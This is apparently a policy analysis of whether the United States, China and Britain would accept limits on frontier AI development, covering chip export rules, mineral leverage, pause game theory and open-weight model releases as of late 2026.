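| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, develop fast 9% |
| Pew Research Center | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 50%, more excited 10%, most others equally both |
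| Future of Life Institute | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never 64%; as fast as possible without regulation 5% |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its result deserves some caution, but Gallup has no such aim and found even stronger support for going slower. In Gallup's survey, about four in five people also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. None of the questions in the table were about an agreement with China. Many Americans would probably like both safety rules and a lead, and these polls do not show which they would give up.

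On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence that people want an AI treaty, but they give politicians a reason to be seen restraining the industry. If such votes slow construction nationally, the United States will give up some of its advantage in compute without getting anything from China in return.

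A last reason for restraint is that Washington might get better terms now than later, though this depends on whether the American advantage is growing. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's Sam Winter-Levy reported that some analysts worried American leverage would shrink as China made more chips. Anthropic thinks the gap in compute is widening, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that forecast is right, the United States can wait without losing the leverage it gets from chips, but if it is wrong, the best time for a deal may already be passing.

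### Who controls the chips

No single country makes an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest patterns. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. American export law still covers most of this chain, because it applies to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, software or tools.

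The United States still needs its allies, especially to restrict sales of the machines that would let China make better chips itself. A Senate bill would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

The best chip that China may legally buy is Nvidia's H200, an older product. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that fall below both a memory bandwidth limit and a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000.

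TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each shipment.

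These conditions all apply to companies, and none requires the Chinese government to limit what its labs train. When Trump announced the sales in December 2025, he asked for 25 per cent of the revenue in return.

### What changed on 16 November 2026

Before November, a Chinese company that wanted better chips than the H200 could rent them. Anthropic's *2028* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. In May the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026), but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese lab.

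On 16 November the department issued a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

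| How a Chinese company might get advanced American chips | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy them for use in China | Case-by-case licences up to the H200; refusal presumed above it | The same |
| Buy them for a subsidiary abroad | Licence required, refusal presumed | The same |
| Rent them in a foreign data centre | Generally no licence | Supplier needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |
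| Get them through a dealer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Dealer could generally import them without a licence | Shipments to these countries need a licence, with an exemption for American-owned buyers |

The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 750 H200s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier lab needs. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a lab could not stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places and linking them.

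The rule has sizeable gaps. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest such systems, and officials may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is being used to recommend videos or train a language model. Inspectors enforcing an international limit on training would have the same problem.

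Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". For chips already sold abroad, the threat depends largely on the owner wanting more of them.

Commerce also made it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for unapproved designers. And it formally removed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced.

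The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for acting late. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department leads the AI talks with China and also helped write the latest chip controls, so it would be easier for Trump to link the two if he wanted to.

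### Deny, spread or bargain

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguishes three strategies for American AI exports. It mainly concerns countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the categories are also useful for China.

A strategy of control keeps the best chips and models within a small group of allies. Its supporters tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs within a few years, so they think delaying a rival even briefly is valuable. They also worry that if more countries join the race, everyone will have less time for testing.

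Supporters of diffusion want American technology to spread quickly, before customers settle on Chinese alternatives. Many of them expect AI to change economies over decades, as electricity did, in which case a lead of a few months matters little. They point to British export controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they believe mostly limited the market for British companies.

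Under a strategy of leverage, the United States sells the technology in return for concessions. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, two researchers who favour this strategy, would ask buyers for safety measures such as reporting AI incidents and protecting model weights from theft. Others would ask for votes at the United Nations or military bases. Winter-Levy sees practical problems with this. A government that undervalues its chips gives away a strategic technology for little, and one that overvalues them may drive the buyer to a Chinese supplier. Negotiations also take time, and Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42.

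Current policy resembles control towards China and diffusion towards most other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule is explicitly meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Meanwhile, the administration promotes American AI abroad and exempts American-owned data centres from the new licence for the five countries.

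The policy also provides some leverage, but the United States uses it for trade. Trump asked for money for the H200, and if he is right about Lutnick, concern for relations with Beijing may have delayed enforcement. Neither the January rule nor the November one offers China anything in return for limiting its AI.

### Could chips buy restraint?

Anthropic expects a large American lead to provide leverage over Beijing on AI governance, and wants to secure that lead by tightening chip controls. The two aims are compatible up to a point, but a control that Washington will never relax provides no leverage, because China would gain nothing by complying. At some stage the United States would have to offer China more chips, or at least promise not to tighten the controls further.

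One objection to selling chips is that it would shrink the lead that makes an agreement safe. Gan's model of a pause gives a rough idea of how many chips would be too many. In the model, if the follower cannot copy the leader, a six-month lead is long enough for an agreement to begin if the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, but not if it has half.

China now has about a seventh of American compute. Based on the two countries' shares of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, China would need about 1.4 million more H200s to reach a quarter of the American level and about 4.4 million more to reach half. These estimates are crude, and both would be higher today because the American stock has grown. Still, they suggest that Washington could sell a limited quantity of chips without making a pause unworkable, although the objection holds for large sales.

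A more awkward problem is that Beijing may not want what Washington could safely sell. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. They might value newer chips or chipmaking machines more, but those would also do the most to close China's gap with the United States. If the buyer later broke the agreement, a chip would keep working, and a chipmaking machine would keep producing more, at least while the buyer could maintain it.

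Rented computing power would be a better thing to trade. The provider can cut a customer off within minutes, and can often see how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Now that suppliers need a licence, Washington could offer to approve access to an agreed number of chips, in Malaysia for example, for as long as China kept to a limit on training. Tang reports that the rule also requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, information that inspectors would need anyway.

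Such an offer would have weaknesses. A Chinese lab would be reluctant to train its best model on machines that Washington could switch off, and switching them off would not take away any model the lab had already trained. American promises about chips are also hard to trust. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, opened the way for the H200 in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November. Beijing might reasonably ask to receive what it was promised before meeting its own commitments.

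The United States may be able to secure modest restraint from China without offering chips in return. Beijing agreed to the alert system in September while the H200 was still the best chip it could buy, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days after Commerce issued the November rule. The controls did not prevent either step. No comparable evidence exists for a limit on training, which would require China to give up far more.

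### What Washington would sign

| Level of restraint | Likely American position at the end of 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Propose | Bessent says both sides have agreed to a direct channel |
| Limits on use | Accept if narrow | Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in major military action |
| Testing before release | Accept an exchange of methods; refuse a Chinese say over American releases | Bessent expects to share testing practices; the American framework is secret |
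| Limits on training | Refuse for American labs | Trump wants to keep the lead; the November rule restricts only foreign labs |
| A verified pause | Refuse | Bessent's "We can't pause" |

Limits on use would probably stay narrow because, as Werbach argues, many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, are also valuable to armies and intelligence services. Neither country is likely to give them up. Testing could expand further. The administration has already delayed or withdrawn American models, so it is familiar with the idea that a government may hold back a release.

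A serious accident could change the American position on training, particularly if it hurt many people and nobody could plausibly blame China. The July break-ins did not change it, though they may have helped bring about the alert system. If there were good evidence that China would stop too, the American response would show whether Bessent meant what he said.

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. It cannot make Trump negotiate, and he can veto its bills. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But Congress can hold hearings, and a committee with subpoena power could demand the secret testing framework. Morrison Foerster notes predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinize how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China.

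Congress may make a bargain over chips harder to reach. The outgoing House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. If the new Congress enacted similar measures, a president who wanted to trade computing power for a limit on Chinese training would need its consent, and lawmakers who favour safety rules at home could still vote against giving China more chips. The Commerce Department will have to decide how to treat overseas data centres with Chinese customers by their deadline, about six weeks into the new session.

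## What China gains and loses from restraint

If the Commerce Department refuses those licences, Chinese labs will lose some of the best chips they use and may fall further behind. That would give China a good reason to want the race to stop, although stopping now would leave it in second place.

### The follower's dilemma

If AI systems soon take over most AI research, the country with the most chips would probably widen its lead, and the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. An agreement that stopped both countries before that point would spare China a race it would probably lose. It would also lower the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt China whoever caused it.

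Chinese labs have stayed within about six months of the frontier despite the chip controls, and Beijing may think they can catch up. A freeze would take away that chance.

How much China would lose depends on how an agreement sets its limits. It could hold each country's labs at their own current level, which would preserve the American lead for as long as the agreement lasted. Or it could set one ceiling for everyone, for example at the ability of the best American model on the day of signing. Chinese labs could then keep advancing until they reached the ceiling, which takes about a year in Gan's model of a pause. Beijing would prefer the common ceiling, under which the United States would give up its lead.

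China's gains from a pause also depend on whether it covers chips. A pause in training that let chip factories keep running would give Huawei time to improve its chips, while a freeze on compute would lock in the American advantage. In Gan's model, a compute freeze stops the response window from shrinking, so the pause that would most reassure Washington would also hurt Beijing most.

Restraint may do less harm to China's economic plans, because much of what Beijing wants from AI is wider use in factories, services and public administration, under a policy called AI Plus. Companies could do a lot of that with the models they already have, even if nobody trained a better one for several years.

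### Why a pause can look like containment

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (official transcript, *Full text*; Xi, 2026). He did not name the United States, but it was clear enough that he meant it. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, Beijing regards American controls on chips and model weights as attempts to keep technological hegemony.

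A Chinese official could find plenty of support for this view in American sources. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because such a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing. The Commerce Department wrote its November rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. If supporters of those policies then propose a joint limit on training, Beijing could reasonably ask whether the limit is one more control.

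The suspicion is also convenient, since a government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can call it containment. American negotiators could test how sincere the suspicion is by offering a limit that applies to American and Chinese labs from the same day and under the same inspections. So far Washington has not made such an offer.

### What Beijing tells the world

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the 2025 conference. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good that benefits mankind". Its safety proposals are for countries to test AI systems for risks, regulate them in tiers and share information about threats. It does not propose a ceiling on training or a pause.

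Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists three priorities for WAICO: helping poorer countries build AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

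China is the only WAICO member that hosts a frontier lab, so the organisation has no way to limit American models. The United States is unlikely to join, or to move the subject to the UN. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists the UN's role among the main points on which the two governments disagree. WAICO looks more useful to China for winning friends and customers among developing countries than for negotiating restraint.

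In his speech, Xi said AI must always remain under human control and called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically. But she does not think the speech establishes that China's leaders worry about the same failures as foreign AI safety researchers. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and by that they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

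Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the change has more to do with China's position in the AI race. While Chinese models lagged well behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, Beijing needs to sound responsible if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Chinese scientists have been more specific than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a statement of red lines for AI, including that no system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. The statement is not binding, but it means Chinese negotiators could find experts at home who already support such limits.

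### What Chinese labs have to do at home

China's main safety document for advanced AI comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The 2025 version of its framework lists loss of human control as a risk, and GCSP describes Chinese frameworks as requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly. But the TC260 framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

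The binding rules mostly concern services for the public. A chatbot must pass a security assessment before launch. The assessment deals largely with what the chatbot tells users, including about politics, and does not cover models that a lab trains for internal research. Lu writes that China emphasises the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which companies build applications.

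But the rules are getting stricter. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that cites the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that China published as many national standards on AI safety in the first half of 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024. Leading Chinese labs have also signed a voluntary safety pledge. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

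The most concrete step came in October 2026, when the government published draft export controls on AI hacking tools. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. If officials applied the final rules to general-purpose models that can do these things, labs could no longer freely publish those models' weights. Beijing would then have a domestic limit and could propose that the United States adopt a matching one.

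China's government talks abroad about keeping AI under human control. At home, it closely supervises what chatbots tell the public but leaves the training of powerful models mostly to the labs. The United States does not limit training either, so neither government could credibly complain about the other.

### Minerals with an expiry date

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics, and refines more than 90 per cent of them. In October 2025 it announced its widest export controls on them yet, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same kind of rule for chips. After trade talks, Beijing suspended the new controls for a year.

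China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it was due to expire. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the extension to negotiations over a broader trade deal. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that other controls remain in force. China has also suspended a separate ban on metals used in chips and military equipment, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) gives the new dates for that suspension.

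| Chinese control | What it covers | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, used in magnets for electric cars and missiles | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more elements, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the American military, 2024 | All items with both civilian and military uses | In force |
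| Ban on selected materials for the United States, 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

The timing and length of the second extension suggest that Beijing uses these controls as bargaining leverage. The extension came on 24 November, eight days after Washington restricted rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the American rule, according to China Money Network, and letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill. But it lasts only two months, while the previous one lasted a year, so American negotiators will soon have to ask again.

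Minerals give China good leverage. Rare earth exports earn little by Chinese standards, so stopping them costs China much less than it costs the factories that need them. New refineries take years to build. Chinese officials can also tighten or loosen licences within days.

China's leverage from mineral supplies is limited by how much it can ask for in return. China Focus, drawing on the political scientist William Norris, argues that economic pressure works only when the demand is small enough for the target to concede. The threat of a shortage might persuade Washington to delay a chip rule, but it is unlikely to persuade Washington to stop training frontier models if American leaders believe national survival depends on them. Each threat also encourages other countries to open mines and refineries, which reduces China's leverage.

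Minerals might work better as a guarantee against another American reversal on chips. If Washington promised access to computing power in return for a limit on Chinese training and then broke the promise, Beijing could respond with mineral controls the same week. Each government would hold something the other needed, so both would have a reason to keep the deal.

China's wider manufacturing strength is harder to use as leverage. China makes most of the world's lithium batteries and a lot of the electrical equipment that data centres need, so an embargo could slow data centre construction in the United States. But Chinese factories would also lose customers and jobs.

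### Why the H200 buys so little

Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips is incomplete. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but the government was withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology.

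Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China had been slow all year. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences but almost no chips were arriving. The first chips eventually reached ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

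An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile of 600,000 H200s would add roughly a third to China's AI compute, raising it from a seventh of the American total to nearly a fifth. The chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days if they were connected as one machine and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Their combined computing power is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power that smugglers had brought into China through 2025.

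Beijing is probably leaving so many chips in warehouses to protect Huawei. Each H200 that a Chinese company installs takes a sale from a domestic chipmaker, which needs the revenue to pay for better designs. China Focus argues that American export controls strengthened Beijing's belief that China must not depend on any other country for technology critical to its security.

Because the Chinese government turns away H200s, an American offer of more would be worth little to it, although Chinese companies would welcome them. Newer chips might tempt the government more, but they would also do more to close the American lead.

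The policy is also a clue to how Beijing sees the race. Refusing chips makes more sense if Beijing expects a contest lasting a decade or more, in which having its own chip industry matters more than a head start. If it expected the next year or two to settle everything, it would take every chip it could get. A government expecting a long race would also see less urgency in a pause and less benefit in a short one. But Beijing may instead be holding out for better chips, or it may have felt able to refuse the H200 because its labs could rent newer ones abroad. The November rule makes renting harder and may change Beijing's calculation.

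On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200 chips in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who had arranged the sales with President Trump, returned as chief executive six days later and could try to revive them, but for now Washington cannot count on having the H200 to offer.

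Beijing seems to want an end to new restrictions more than anything else. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told reporters during the Shenzhen summit in November that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A believable American promise not to tighten the rules further might therefore secure more Chinese restraint than a shipment of chips would. Trump could make such a promise, but the new Congress might not honour it.

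### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight strategy

Chinese labs have won users around the world by publishing their models' weights. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while cheap American open models are scarce. Xi endorsed open source again in July. Nine days earlier, however, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access.

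China could offer to keep its most dangerous models closed in exchange for American concessions. Washington worries about open models because anyone can strip out their safeguards. China may also have less to lose from such a deal over time. Schaefer notes that frontier models are getting so expensive to train that Chinese labs may want to keep them closed and charge for them anyway. But if American negotiators expect that to happen, they will not concede much in return. The deal could also cover only future models, because Beijing cannot recall those that people have already downloaded.

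In October 2026 the Beijing lab Moonshot tried a compromise by removing material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model. It also removed such material from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

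Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. In the test, models had to exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, compares the results with those of two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
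| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The published model failed about twice as many tasks as the uncut one, but the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Another likely reason is that K3.1 Pro was built by training Kimi K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so filtering the new data would not remove what the older model had already learned.

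Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can also try to train the missing skills back in. A hacker who wants a stronger open model can download DeepSeek's.

Moonshot's standard is also weak because a lab that promises only not to extend the frontier may publish a more dangerous model whenever a rival has produced something equally capable. If every lab followed that rule, hacking ability in open models would keep rising, a little behind the leading models. A fixed limit would work better, but a single company that adopted one would lose users to DeepSeek. Beijing could help by imposing the same limit on all Chinese labs.

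Still, the case is encouraging for negotiators. A Chinese lab facing heavy competition gave up some capability for safety reasons, apparently without a government order, and measured how much it lost. Kimi K3.1 Pro nonetheless led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, so the restraint does not seem to have hurt it much.

### The power to refuse

No training limit can last long without China, because its labs would catch up with American labs that had stopped. Beijing therefore has a veto over any serious agreement, and it can use that veto without losing it, unlike its leverage from minerals or open weights.

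China's veto over an agreement is valuable only if the United States wants one. At the end of 2026 the American government does not want to limit its own labs, so Beijing gains nothing by withholding consent. That could change quickly after a bad accident. China could then demand major concessions, such as a common ceiling or relief from chip controls, although it would also be exposed to the danger that had alarmed Washington.

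### Would China sign and carry on in secret?

Many Americans who oppose a pause expect China to cheat. The AI Futures Project takes this objection seriously in Plan A, its scenario for avoiding an AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as the central part of the plan. To win, a secret Chinese project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent in its scenario and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

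Under Gan's payoffs, a state that keeps the agreement gets 2.5, one that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and both states get 1.0 if the race resumes. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success and every failure restarts the race, its expected value is 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.22, less than half the value of compliance.

The result depends heavily on how the United States responds to a violation, which matters at least as much as the quality of the inspections. If the United States discovered the project, protested and kept to the pause anyway, China would still get about 2.5 from a failed attempt to cheat. Cheating would then be worth 2.57, slightly more than compliance, even with a 10 per cent chance of success.

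Another objection, from a reader on the project's blog, is that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing even if its secret project failed. That gives China a good reason to sign but little reason to cheat, since complying honestly would bring the same slowdown without the risk of discovery. Insurance is a more plausible motive for cheating. Beijing cannot see what American labs are doing with their unreleased models, and it may keep a secret project going because it assumes that Washington has one.

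Whether inspectors would find a project depends partly on how many chips it uses. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a frontier-sized training run in a month, would need about 140 megawatts of electricity. A site that uses that much power is hard to hide from satellites, although China has many industrial sites that use as much. The project would also need a few hundred skilled researchers, whose former colleagues would notice their absence.

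The smuggled chips are a bigger problem for the optimists. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is almost three times what such a cluster would need, and inspectors can't tell whether chips are missing unless they know how many there were at the start. An agreement would probably have to begin by letting China declare its smuggled chips without penalty.

The estimate of less than 10 per cent seems reasonable for the first year of a pause, when a secret project would be small and have a long way to go. It is harder to defend for later years if compute keeps growing and the response window shrinks. Published research would also help a secret project. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic argues that the most effective way to slow progress would be to stop researchers from sharing new knowledge with one another, which Plan A does not propose.

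### Which limits Beijing might accept

| Level of restraint | Likely Chinese position at the end of 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Accept, and propose wider versions | Xi agreed to an alert system in September; the 2025 Action Plan favours sharing information on threats |
| Limits on use | Propose | Xi wants human control; the October draft already restricts exports of AI hacking tools |
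| Testing before release | Accept shared methods; refuse American access to unreleased Chinese models | Chinese guidance supports testing; Beijing is worried about leaks of technology |
| Limits on training | Refuse a freeze that preserves the American lead; consider a common ceiling if chip controls also ease | The follower's dilemma; no binding limit at home |
| A verified pause | Refuse, unless the United States also stops and accepts the same inspections | Suspicion of containment; inspections could reveal weaknesses and smuggled chips |

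The first three rows are close to the likely American position, though the two governments would probably argue about hacking when discussing limits on use. China's draft controls cover exports and would not stop its own intelligence services from using the same tools.

The rows on training and a pause are the least certain, because Beijing has never had to answer a serious offer. Its public statements neither propose such limits nor rule them out. Offering a common ceiling would reveal the most about China's position, because it would remove China's best argument against limits, that the leading country wants to lock in its lead.

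Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before the trade truce expires on 10 January. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. But minerals, tariffs and chips will probably take up most of the Miami meeting, and Beijing has little reason to offer a limit on AI training while it can get the next chip rule delayed in exchange for a few more months of gallium exports.

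## What the United Kingdom gains and loses from restraint

At the Miami summit, the United States will hand the presidency of the G20 to Britain for 2027. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants to use the year to reach an international agreement on AI safety. He has no power over a frontier lab's training runs and few chips to offer, so he would be asking the United States and China, both much stronger countries, to limit a technology that Britain mostly buys from abroad.

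### Why restraint suits Britain

Britain faces the dangers of frontier AI whether or not it builds any. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI.

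He also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But the National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

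Britain would lose much less from a joint limit on training than the United States or China would, because no British-owned company trains models at the frontier. The economic benefits Britain expects come mainly from using AI. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. British companies could get part of that gain from existing models, though a long freeze would deprive them of better ones.

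Britain might make money from stricter rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe an industry of British firms that check AI systems for safety and reliability. It provides about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That looks very optimistic, but mandatory testing would bring these firms customers.

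### What Britain could lose

The larger losses would come from pressing for limits that Washington opposes. American companies could respond by investing less. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during President Trump's state visit, that promised £150 billion of investment in Britain. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold, which weakens any threat to cancel it. London's research jobs are a more immediate concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding there and could put the new posts elsewhere.

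Britain also depends on American companies for basic services. Martin (2026) reports in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* that Amazon's cloud is integral to the health service, the defence ministry, the tax authority, the police and the courts. After Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, its officials lost access to their email accounts. Few people expect him to do anything similar to Britain, because it would badly hurt American companies too. But a government that depends on those companies will think carefully before provoking him.

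Britain also relies on the United States for intelligence, and in September Burnham announced that the two countries were developing an AI defence partnership to protect critical infrastructure. He gave no details. If the partnership includes early access to American hacking models, Britain could lose that access in a dispute over AI rules.

Still, the United Kingdom sometimes defies the United States. It has kept its tax on digital services, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media, despite American complaints about the burden on US firms. Unlike these rules, which affect what the firms earn in Britain, a limit on training would affect what they can build in the United States.

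### From Bletchley to the United Nations

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The declaration committed them to cooperate but set no limits. On the second day a smaller group of governments and labs, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before release.

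Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has not introduced a bill to do this.

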